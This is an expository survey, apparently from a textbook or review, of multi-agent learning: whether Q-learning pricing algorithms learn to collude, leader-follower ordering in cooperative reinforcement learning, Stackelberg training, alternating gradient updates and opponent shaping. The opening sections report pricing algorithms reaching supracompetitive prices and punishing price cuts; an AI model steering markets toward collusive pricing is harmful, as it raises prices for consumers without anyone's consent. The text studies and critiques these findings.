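*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* explains why updating only the chosen action's estimate matters. While both algorithms defect, their estimates for defection fall, but their estimates for cooperation hardly change because they rarely try it. Those estimates still reflect the time when the other algorithm was cooperating, so cooperation soon looks better again. If algorithms update all their estimates at the same speed, the outdated estimates disappear, and the paper proves that such algorithms learn to defect in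 the prisoner's dilemma.

The paper also calculates how much exploration is needed to prevent these cycles. In its version of the dilemma, two players each decide whether to put $2 into a shared pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. If both players start with the same estimates, a continuous approximation of their learning always leads to defection when the exploration rate is at least

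1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

If *g* is 1.2, exploring in about 18% of rounds is enough. If *g* is 1.8, cooperation is so profitable that the players would have to explore in two thirds of rounds. If they explore less often than the threshold, some starting estimates lead them to cooperate at least half the time.

### Is the collusion real?

Den Boer and colleagues argue that the results of Calvano and colleagues give no reason for alarm, and that the same criticism applies to other studies with similar Q-learners. Their main objection is that the algorithms learn too slowly, needing at least 400,000 periods to settle. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1% of a firm's total discounted profit, and during those 165 periods the algorithms priced at random more than 99% of the time.

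Any extra profit that matters to the firm therefore comes from the set of available prices. Choosing prices at random from the original set earns more than competition does, but if the set is centred on the competitive price, it earns 22% less. A higher discount factor would make later profits count for more, but in simulations with only two prices, the share of runs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1.

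Den Boer and colleagues used the two-price version to examine what the algorithms had learned. With two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and they could check all 256 pairs of strategies. In the possible equilibria, both firms always defect, both use grim trigger, or both use Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Win-Stay Lose-Shift becomes an equilibrium only once random exploration has fallen below about 29%. In 1,000 runs, 41% of pairs ended up with Win-Stay Lose-Shift, 2.4% with grim trigger and 3.6% with constant defection. The other 53% were not in equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of their high profits did not come from collusive equilibria.

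They also show that a price war followed by recovery does not prove that firms are in a collusive equilibrium. Suppose firms A and B both charge the high price unless A alone undercut in the last period, in which case both charge the low price. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. This looks like punishment, and it makes A's cut unprofitable if the discount factor is above 0.27. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could earn more by undercutting in every period, a strategy it has failed to find.

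This counterexample also limits what Conjeaud and colleagues can infer from the shape of responses to price cuts. The objection applies less to Klein's 667 collusive runs, because he checked directly that neither algorithm could gain by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues made a similar check, and in their representative experiment each algorithm's strategy was a best response to the other's in about half of the sessions. But in both studies, the algorithms need far more periods to learn than a firm with the same discount factor would care about.

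A firm may also have no reason to use Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues matched it against Exp3, a standard learning algorithm that does not use the rival's past prices. They measured the index over total discounted profits so that slow learning would lower an algorithm's score. The two did about equally well with a discount factor of 0.95, but their results differed greatly with a factor of 0.9999.

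| Firm's algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

*Collusion index based on the firm's own discounted profits. The choice of available prices is the reason that all values are positive.*

A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever algorithm its rival uses, but two firms using Q-learning earn more than two firms using Exp3. If these were the only options, choosing an algorithm would be a prisoner's dilemma. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the firms in these experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. It argues that such close synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

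The assumption that independent firms could arrive at collusive settings without an agreement is easier to defend than some of the others. Conjeaud let two firms choose their own exploration rates before their memoryless Q-learners played a class of social dilemmas that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Every equilibrium of this choice gave both firms more than the competitive payoff. A firm can secure at least some of this gain with an algorithm that never explores, because such an algorithm can cooperate but switches to defection if its rival exploits it. Firms tended to explore more than was good for their joint profit, which weakened collusion without ending it. But Conjeaud still assumes that both firms use Q-learning and care only about long-run average profits, so the objections about speed and rival algorithms still stand. The firms also move simultaneously, and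 the experiments with separate moves suggest that memoryless collusion depends on simultaneous moves.

Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that learning was slow and suggested that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing algorithms that had each trained with a different partner. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that this is still far too slow, and that a firm can't learn what its customers want without selling to them.

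Faster algorithms may weaken the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing (2026)* studies more advanced learners in the same simulated market. In some runs, they reached collusive prices much faster than the original Q-learners, and their strategies were best responses to each other. But den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms priced more competitively. Greater learning ability can help an algorithm discover either that punishment works or that a price cut is profitable.

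*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm? (2025)* concedes that Q-learning is too slow for live markets but points out that a firm could skip the learning and program the same rule for punishing price cuts. This is a reason to worry about pricing software, but not about algorithms that learn to collude without anyone intending it. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* also accepts that software written with collusive intent could be a threat.

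Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing algorithms may learn to collude. Klein recounts a 2020 study in which Assad and colleagues used changes in pricing behaviour to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing algorithms. When two competing stations had both adopted them, their margins rose by 28% on average. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with the algorithms learning to coordinate. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it punished price cuts.

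## Can training make use of a leader and a follower?

The pricing algorithms learned under whatever timing their market imposed. A designer who controls training can also make agents decide in order when their environment sets no order. One agent decides, the next decides knowing that choice, and the environment may still carry out both actions at the same time. Researchers have used such orders to improve coordination in teams that share a reward, and to lead agents with different interests to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

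### Splitting two good outcomes evenly

Suppose two agents each choose left or right and share a reward of 1 if they choose differently. Fu, Yu and colleagues call this the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the first agent goes left with probability *p* and the second independently goes left with probability *q*, they reach left-right with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and right-left with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. These probabilities are equal only if *p* = *q*, when each is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter. Independent agents that reach the two good outcomes equally often therefore fail at least half the time.

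The agents can avoid this if the second one's policy depends on the first one's action. The first tosses a coin and the second picks the other side, so each good outcome occurs half the time and they never fail. A traffic light that both could see would have the same effect.

Independent agents can still earn the full reward by always choosing the same one of the two outcomes. Fu and colleagues proved that policy-gradient learners can find such a solution if each has its own policy. If the agents share a single policy and can't tell themselves apart, both go left with the same probability and average at most 0.5. In this game, deciding in order makes behaviour more varied but does not raise the highest possible reward.

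The variety of successful combinations grows quickly with the size of the team. When four agents each choose among four actions and must all choose differently, 24 of the 256 combinations succeed. Agents that conditioned on earlier actions learned to use all 24, while independent agents always settled on one.

Fu and colleagues also had two agents cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Agents with separate policies reached the best possible score, but in the example shown, the same agent always crossed first. When the agents decided in order, the first to decide sometimes crossed and sometimes waited, and the second adapted to that choice. Deciding in order can therefore keep a pair from settling into a convention in which the same agent always gives way.

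In the video game StarCraft II, making decisions in order also led agents to a tactic that the other policy-gradient methods in the study never found. Two marines stood still and took turns shooting at an enemy that always moved towards its latest attacker, so it went back and forth between them until it died.

### Deciding agent by agent

Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, extended ordered decisions to larger teams. Their Multi-Agent Transformer produces a team's actions one at a time, much as a language model produces words. One part of the network reads every agent's observation, and another outputs the agents' actions in order, each given the actions before it. The environment carries out all the actions in the same time step, so the order exists only inside the network.

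The method relies on a theorem about advantages, where an action's advantage is how much it raises the expected reward above what the current policies would earn. By the theorem, a joint action's advantage equals the sum of the agents' individual advantages, if each is calculated given the actions of the agents before it. So if every agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, the team improves. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions, but if they choose in turn, they consider only 50 options.

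Improving at every step does not guarantee the best result, as a game from *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* can illustrate.

| First agent's choice | Second agent plays 1 | Second agent plays 2 | Second agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −10 |

*Both agents receive the reward shown.*

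If both agents choose at random, their average reward is 0. Option 2 gives the first agent an average reward of 2/3, more than either alternative, so its advantage is 2/3. The second agent then does best with option 2, which raises the reward to 2 and has an advantage of 4/3. The advantages add up to 2, as the theorem requires, but the agents have missed the reward of 10. As in the stag hunt, the first agent will discover the better option only if it tries option 1 again after the second has learned how to respond.

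Wen and colleagues compared their method, in which agents choose in order and see earlier actions, with a version in which agents choose independently. Across 15 StarCraft battles, the ordered version had a higher win rate in ten and the same rate in five. The largest gap was 100% against 86.9%. But the independent agents also chose without the pooled observations that the full network uses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing earlier actions.

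### Does it matter who decides first in a team?

The order of the agents seems to matter in practice, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as a key modelling choice. In theory, it should not matter to a team that shares both its reward and its observations, because the best joint action is the same in every order.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PMAT*, trained a network to choose the order in which agents decide. Ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so trying every order is impractical. The network scores each agent's observation, and agents with higher scores tend to decide earlier. In a football game, for example, a player with a clear view of the goal might decide to shoot before the player with the ball decides to pass.

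| Task | Simultaneous decisions (MAPPO) | Transformer, default order | Transformer, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, identical units | 75.0% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 58.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Football, pass and shoot | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| Football, counterattack | 0.588 | 0.780 | 0.899 |

*Win rates for StarCraft and average scores for football.*

In StarCraft, learning the order helped more when the team's units had different abilities. A random order did worse than a learned one and made results less stable in some tasks. But the theory behind the Multi-Agent Transformer guarantees that training ends in a Nash equilibrium only if the order changes.

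A gain of ten percentage points is modest compared with differences between studies. In the battle with mixed units, the same simultaneous method, MAPPO, won 81.8% of the time in the experiments by Wen and colleagues but 58.8% in those by Hu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues reached 90.6% with simultaneous policies that received each agent's identity as an input. Training length and other settings may matter at least as much as the order.

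*Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, by Liu and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason why the order of moves matters. The strategies of *n* agents must satisfy certain conditions to be a Stackelberg equilibrium. For the same strategies to be an equilibrium under a second order too, they must satisfy *n* more conditions, and usually no set of strategies satisfies them all. The paper allows for exceptions, and a shared reward is one, because the joint action that is best for everyone satisfies both sets of conditions. The paper's own experiments used shared rewards, so the large order effects it found probably came from the learning process.

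They also trained a higher-level policy to change the order as a simulated body moved. In one task, it used each of two orders about half the time, although one worked less well when used throughout. This method earned the highest average reward in all four comparisons. But STEP, an earlier method with a fixed order, did worse in all four than HAPPO, whose agents act simultaneously. Imposing an order therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, even in a team.

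In *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025), accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test also ranged from 48% to 78% depending on the order in which three language models answered. The two worst orders both ended with the smallest model.

### A leader that expects a best response

When agents have different interests, the order in which they decide can change the equilibrium. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, used this effect to train agents in games with several equilibria. They tested this approach on two games, Escape and Maintain.

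| Leader's choice | Escape: X | Escape: Y | Escape: Z | Maintain: X | Maintain: Y | Maintain: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 15 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 20, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 30, 0 | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |

*The follower chooses X, Y or Z. The leader's payoff stands first in each cell.*

In Escape, both agents do best at C and Z, but a learner that explores at random will often find A and X first. In Maintain, A and X would suit both agents well. It is the Stackelberg equilibrium, because a leader that expects the follower to make its best response gets 20 from A, 10 from B and 5 from C. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could get 30 by switching to B while the follower still plays X. The follower would then respond with Y, leaving the leader with 10 and the follower with 5.

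The simplest version of the method keeps one estimate per agent for every pair of actions in every state. After each step, it updates them as follows:

1. For each action the leader could take in the new state, find the response that the follower's estimates favour.
2. Among these pairs, find the one with the highest estimate for the leader.
3. Use both agents' estimates for that pair as the value of the new state.

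The leader's update is then

Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α [ r₁ + γ Q₁(s′, a₁*, a₂*) − Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ]

where a₁* and a₂* are the pair from step 2. Ordinary Q-learning would use the learner's own highest estimate in the new state, with no allowance for how the other agent will respond. The follower's update has the same form, with its own reward and estimates.

Checking every pair is slow when agents have many actions. The full method therefore gives the follower a neural network, its "actor", which takes the leader's action as input and outputs a response. The leader's value estimates, its "critic", then have to cover only one response to each action.

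| Method | Escape: average for each agent | Escape: runs that reached 30 | Maintain: leader | Maintain: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-level actor-critic | 28.5 | 90% | 20 | 15 |
| MADDPG | 23.4 | 56% | 12 | 4.5 |
| Independent Q-networks | 20.55 | 37% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| TD3 | 15.3 | 2% | 11.5 | 5 |

*Results for Escape are from 100 runs. The last three methods treat both agents as simultaneous movers.*

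Two more baselines, designed to be optimistic about a partner's mistakes, never reached 30 in Escape. None of the baselines settled on A and X in Maintain. MADDPG also trains both agents centrally, so central training alone does not explain the bi-level method's success.

After training, the agents can act simultaneously. Each carries a copy of the leader's critic and the follower's actor, so it can work out both actions. The follower doesn't need to see the leader's move, but this leaves nothing in the environment to hold the leader to A. If the leader kept learning by itself against a follower that always chose X, it would discover the reward of 30 and switch to B. The leader stays committed to A only because the designer fixes the agents' policies after training.

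Zhang and colleagues also simulated two cars that meet where a side lane joins a highway. The first to pass gets 50 and the second gets 10, but each loses 10 if they crash. When the main-lane car was the leader, it went first in 72.2% of trials, compared with 37.5% to 58.2% under three simultaneous methods. In most of the other trials, the side-lane car had started too fast to wait. Having a leader did not make driving safer, as the cars crashed in about 2.6% of trials, compared with 0.5% for independent Q-networks.

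The convergence proof assumes that, at every stage of learning, some pair of actions gives both agents their highest payoff. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The method worked in Maintain even though Maintain doesn't meet this condition.

### Followers that learn before the leader earns anything

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) separates the two agents' learning more completely. The leader's policy stays fixed while the follower learns to respond to it, and then the two play one more episode. The leader treats the whole process as one long episode with reward only in the last part.

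The delay prevents the leader from profiting while the follower is still learning. In Maintain, suppose the follower starts by choosing X and takes ten episodes to learn a better response to B. If those episodes counted, the leader would get 30 in each by choosing B. If only the final episode counts, the leader gets 10 from B and 20 from A, so it learns to choose A. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that an optimal leader policy under this arrangement forms a Stackelberg equilibrium with the follower's response.

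Training a new follower for every policy the leader tries would take a long time, so a designer can instead train one follower in advance to respond to any leader policy. This follower finds out the leader's policy by querying the leader. Because it knows the policy and not just the latest action, the leader can also commit to a random choice. In principle, a leader could then learn the 49% mixture that earned 3.49 in Conitzer and Sandholm's game.

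STEP, the fixed-order method that performed worse than HAPPO, comes from *Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Within each time step, each agent sees the state and the actions, rather than the policies, of all agents before it. The first agent learns the value of its choices given the others' responses, so ordinary learning should move the group towards a Stackelberg equilibrium.

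### Who benefits from the order?

The case for training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium is that it is usually unique and often better for both agents. Zhang and colleagues studied thousands of games with random payoffs and found that when the two players' payoffs were highly correlated, both the leader and the follower earned more at the Stackelberg equilibrium than at the average Nash equilibrium.

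The claim does not hold for all games. In the quantity duopoly described earlier, having a leader lowered both the follower's profit and joint profit, and in a one-round prisoner's dilemma both players defect even with a leader.

If only one agent is tempted to defect, who leads can decide whether they cooperate. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two agents get 40 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect. If only agent 1 defects, it gets 80 and agent 2 gets nothing. If only agent 2 defects, both get nothing. When agent 1 leads, it cooperates because agent 2 will match whatever it does, but when agent 2 leads, it defects because agent 1 would exploit its cooperation. The tempted agent should lead here, since it can't exploit the other if it moves first.

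The leader can also change during a game. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi add a mediator, a separate learner that picks the leader at each step and tries to maximize the worst-off agent's total reward.

This version of Chicken lasts four steps. At each step, a leader that drives straight gets 7 and the follower gets 2, but if the leader brakes, both get 6. If one agent always leads and drives straight, the other gets a total of 8. If they take turns leading and each drives straight when leading, each gets 18, and if the leader always brakes, each gets 24. Alternating therefore makes the split equal but gives a leader no reason to brake.

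The mediator provides a reason by taking past rewards into account. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi illustrated this with a simple rule that made agent A the leader whenever it had earned no more than agent B. A learned to brake for the first three steps, which kept it the leader, and then to drive straight in the last step, when there was no later step to lead. To prevent this, the full mediator can threaten to transfer rewards between the agents at the end of the game. With that threat, A braked in all four steps.

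In Chicken, the full mediator reached the best possible result for the worst-off agent with both two and four players, and it came close in the prisoner's dilemma. It did better than a fixed leader, alternation or a vote. Results under voting varied widely because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader.

The prisoner's dilemma in this study is easier than the usual one because the follower automatically copies the leader. A leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower loses 2. In an ordinary dilemma, the follower would be tempted to defect after seeing the leader cooperate. The mediator therefore solves the problem of selfish leaders, but not of followers that fail to return cooperation.

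In both games, these agents reached similar solutions whether they learned in turn or all at once. When they learned in turn, each agent updated its policy for 100 episodes while the others' policies stayed fixed.

### What an imposed order costs

Ordered decisions take longer to make. The Multi-Agent Transformer can train on all agents' actions in parallel because the earlier actions are already recorded. In use, it has to produce the actions one at a time, so decision time grows with the number of agents. Fu and colleagues add that ordered decisions also make learning slower than with independent policies, particularly in games with many agents.

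Each agent also needs access to earlier agents' decisions. Fu and colleagues assume a perfect channel for sharing them, which robots with unreliable radio links may not have. The bi-level actor-critic needs no channel because each agent calculates the other's action. This calculation is exact only if both agents observe the same state. Otherwise, each agent needs an additional network that approximates the joint solution from its own observations.

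The leader also depends on the follower to respond as expected. In Maintain, the leader earns 20 from A if the follower chooses X and nothing if it chooses Y or Z. A designer who trains both agents can check the follower's response in advance, but an agent trained by someone else might respond differently. The two designers may not even have agreed on which agent leads. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents both trained as leaders would each go to their own favourite concert and earn nothing.

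## Does it matter which agent learns first or faster?

Agents that always act simultaneously can still differ in when they learn. This made little difference in the mediator experiments, but in other settings the order of updates determines whether learning remains stable, and a slow learner can become the leader of a fast one.

### Two learners and one payoff

Suppose agent A picks a number *x*, agent B picks a number *y*, and B pays A the amount *xy*. Matching pennies has this form, because if A shows heads with probability (1 + *x*)/2 and B with probability (1 + *y*)/2, A wins *xy* on average. In the only equilibrium, both numbers are 0, so each player shows heads half the time.

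Each agent learns by gradient steps, repeatedly moving its number in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the other number stayed the same. With a step size of η, A adds η*y* to its number and B subtracts η*x* from its own. Both use the old numbers if they update together, but B uses A's new number if they update in turn.

| Round | Together: *x*, *y* | Distance from equilibrium | In turn: *x*, *y* | Distance from equilibrium |
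|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 0 | 8.0 | 8, 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 8, −4 | 8.9 | 8, −4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6, −8 | 10.0 | 6, −7 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 2, −11 | 11.2 | 2.5, −8.25 | 8.6 |
| 4 | −3.5, −12 | 12.5 | −1.63, −7.44 | 7.6 |

*The step size is 1/2.*

When the agents update together, the distance grows by about 12% every round and reaches about 75 after 20 rounds. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. When the agents update in turn, the distance always stays between about 7.2 and 9.2. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that updating in turn keeps the quantity *x*²/η + *y*²/η + *xy* constant. It equals 128 in every row of the example. Because it is constant, *x* and *y* stay bounded for any step size below 2.

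With infinitely small steps, the agents would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. When both agents update at once, each step follows a straight line that touches the circle, so it always ends slightly outside. When they alternate, B responds to A's new position, which bends the path back. Bailey and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as leapfrogging, a standard method for simulating systems such as planetary orbits.

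In both versions, agents that update in turn keep cycling around the equilibrium without reaching it, but their average strategies can still approach it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies agents whose strategies must stay within a fixed set, as probabilities must, and gives conditions under which the error of the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

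### The slower learner can lead

A slow learner can lead a fast one, just as a firm that rarely changes its price can lead a faster rival. In the quantity duopoly, if firm B adjusts its output every day and firm A only once a month, B soon settles on its best response to whatever A produces. If A compares its monthly profits, it will therefore learn to produce the leader's output of 6.

A slow learner leads only if it judges each choice by the results after the fast learner has responded. Suppose A, the slow learner, instead adjusts by gradient steps that treat B's current output as fixed. When A produces 6 and B produces 3, A expects to gain by cutting its output, so the firms drift back to 4 each, however rarely A adjusts.

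*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) applied this idea to institutions that use a model to score people who can change the data it receives. Earlier research had treated the institution as the leader, which fits a spam filter that stays in place for months while spammers adapt their emails to it. But if a company retrains its filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers' success depends on the retrained filter, so they should choose emails based on how the filter will change in response. Some ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

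Zrnic and colleagues proved that an institution can choose either order of play by updating much faster or much slower than the people it scores. The result assumes that people learn well enough that their average loss approaches the best they could achieve.

Both sides can do better if the people being scored lead. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from a score, applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2, and the correct weight on an honest score is 1. If all applicants inflate their scores by *m*, the lender's best weight is 1/(1 + *m*²), and each applicant's predicted repayment rises by *m*/(1 + *m*²).

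- If the lender retrains quickly, the applicants lead. They do best to stop at *m* = 1, which raises their predictions by 0.5.
- If the lender commits to a weight first, applicants inflate their scores by the full 2. The lender foresees this and sets the weight at 1/5, so their predictions rise by only 0.4.

The lender's avoidable loss is also lower when the applicants lead, at 0.25 instead of 0.4. This example depends on the lender being unable to add a constant to its predictions, which would cancel inflation that all applicants share. Zrnic and colleagues found the same preference in a classification problem where only people who deserve a negative label inflate their features, so a constant would not cancel the inflation. In their simulations, the fast side updated 200 times for each update by the slow side. Both sides did better with the people leading when people could change their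 features a lot and at most half of them deserved a positive label. The advantage disappeared when people could change their features only slightly or when 90% deserved a positive label.

### People and a machine that adapts

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether a machine's learning speed could decide which equilibrium people reach. They asked 20 people recruited online to move a cursor so as to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor's position *h* and on a number *m* that the machine chose and the person couldn't see. The machine reduced its own cost by gradient steps, which in this game means moving *m* towards *h*:

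*m* ← *m* − α(*m* − *h*)

Each person completed 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adaptation rates α from 0 to 1. At the slowest rate, people's typical choices matched the Nash equilibrium, in which *h* and *m* are both −0.2. The choices shifted as the rate rose, and at the fastest rate they matched the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, in which both are 0.2. The person's cost is 0.144 in the Nash equilibrium and 0.080 in the Stackelberg equilibrium, while the machine's cost is 0.02 in both.

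The experiment's design partly determines the result at the slow end. At a rate of 0, the machine stays at −0.2, which the experimenters chose because it is the machine's part of the Nash equilibrium, so people only had to find their best response to reach that equilibrium. At a rate of 1, *m* copies *h* immediately, and people found that moving the cursor to 0.2 made the bar shortest. Chasnov and colleagues note that the shift would not have occurred if people had also followed simple gradient steps, because changing the speeds of two such learners does not change where they settle.

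In another experiment with 20 different people, the machine became the slow learner. During each 20-second trial, it set *m* to a fixed multiple of *h*. It tried two slightly different multiples in each pair of trials, then adjusted the multiple in the direction that had given it a lower cost. Over ten such rounds, typical choices moved to 0 for both, the machine's ideal outcome. In theory, the machine can reach this outcome by setting *m* to 5/11 of *h*, because the person's best position is then exactly 0. People chose well against the machine's rule, but the person's cost at this outcome is 0.096, higher than when the person led.

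The machine did worse with a more elaborate method. In another experiment with 20 people, the machine estimated how people responded to its actions and then adopted the best rule given that estimate. People adapted to each new rule, and the outcome shifted in their favour.

### Strategies that exploit a learner

A player that never changes its strategy is the slowest possible learner. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, designed two fixed strategies for playing against agents that learn. One of them, "Bully", always takes the action that gives it the highest payoff once the other player best-responds, so it acts as a Stackelberg leader limited to a single action.

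The "Godfather" strategy relies on a threat. It picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than each could guarantee alone, and it starts by playing its half. It continues as long as the other player plays the other half, and otherwise switches in the next round to the action that holds down the other player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is Tit-for-Tat.

Littman and Stone matched both strategies with Q-learners for 30,000 rounds of simultaneous play and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000.

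| Game | Another Q-learner | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

*Average payoff to the strategy named in the column when it faces a Q-learner that remembers its own last action. In all three games, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1.*

Two Q-learners in the stag hunt could settle on either option, but Bully kept hunting stag until the learner joined, so both gained. In Chicken, Bully always drove straight and the learner gave way, which left the learner with about 1.5 per round. Bully achieved nothing in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best response to any fixed action. Godfather succeeded there because its actions depended on the learner's previous actions.

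For Godfather's punishment to work, the learner must connect it with its own earlier action. Against a Q-learner with no memory, Godfather averaged only 1.38 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.39 in the stag hunt. Godfather responds one round late, and by then this learner has no record of what it did.

### What a planner can extract from a no-regret learner

Theorists measure how well an agent has learned by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other player does. The alternating gradient learner that Bailey and colleagues studied meets a stronger standard, since its total regret against any fixed strategy never exceeds a set limit.

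A player that plans ahead can still take advantage of a no-regret learner. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that the planner can earn almost its full Stackelberg payoff per round if none of the learner's actions is redundant. The planner can do this without announcing a commitment. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, it can play top at random in 49% of rounds, and the learner's rewards will eventually lead it to play right.

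In that game, the planner cannot earn more than its Stackelberg payoff of 3.5, because the learner has only two actions. The planner also cannot exceed its Stackelberg payoff in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. When the learner has three or more actions, the planner can sometimes earn more if the learner favours whichever action has the best total so far, as many standard algorithms do. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the planner's Stackelberg payoff is 0, shown here with one of its small payoffs set to 0.1.

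| Planner's choice | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

*The planner's payoff stands first in each cell.*

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the planner chooses top for the first 500 and bottom for the rest. After the first half, left would have earned the learner a total of 50, right 0 and middle −500. The learner therefore starts the second half by playing left, but left now loses 1 each round, so after about 50 rounds right has the best total. Middle is now the best response, but its total starts the second half at −500 and doesn't catch up with right's until the end of the game. The learner therefore plays right for about 450 rounds, and the planner gets 2 in each, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

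The learner ends with a total of about 0, which is also the most that any single action played in every round would have earned, so it has almost no regret. Its mistake shows up only in a stricter measure, swap regret, which is how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action it used with the best alternative for those rounds. Here, playing middle whenever it played right would have earned it about 450 more. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can't exceed its Stackelberg payoff against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero.

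They left open how to compute the planner's best strategy in general. Theorists are still studying how hard that problem is (*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, 2026) and how noise affects the planner's extra gain (*Noise Shapes the Surplus*, 2026).

### Learning with the other learner in mind

The planner in these examples already knows the game. Opponent shaping gives similar foresight to an agent that is itself learning. The agent chooses its actions or updates partly for their effect on what the other agent will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the approach with a method called LOLA.

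Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the value that V₁ will have after the other agent has taken one naive learning step. This adds a second term to its update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ is the agent's own step size and η is the step size it assumes for the other agent. The factor ∇₂V₁ describes how agent 1's reward depends on agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next learning step. Their product moves agent 1 towards policies that make agent 2 learn in ways that increase agent 1's reward.

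In the game with payoff *xy*, the extra term subtracts δη*x* from A's number and δη*y* from B's. When both step sizes are 1/2, two LOLA agents that start at (8, 0) move to (6, −4) and then to (2.5, −6), spiralling inwards even though they update at the same time. Foerster and colleagues found a similar difference in repeated matching pennies, where LOLA agents learned the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases and naive learners never did.

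"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) reports its main result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves. Agents remembered one round and could see each other's exact parameters. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned Tit-for-Tat and averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 for mutual defection. A separate comparison included pairs in which only one agent shaped the other's learning.

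| Agent's method | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

*The agent's average payoff per round.*

An agent gains by switching to LOLA whichever method its partner uses. When only one agent shapes the other, it earns more than its partner, but the naive partner still does better than it would against another naive learner. An agent that expected its partner to use LOLA, and tried to shape it in turn, averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than it would have earned with ordinary LOLA.

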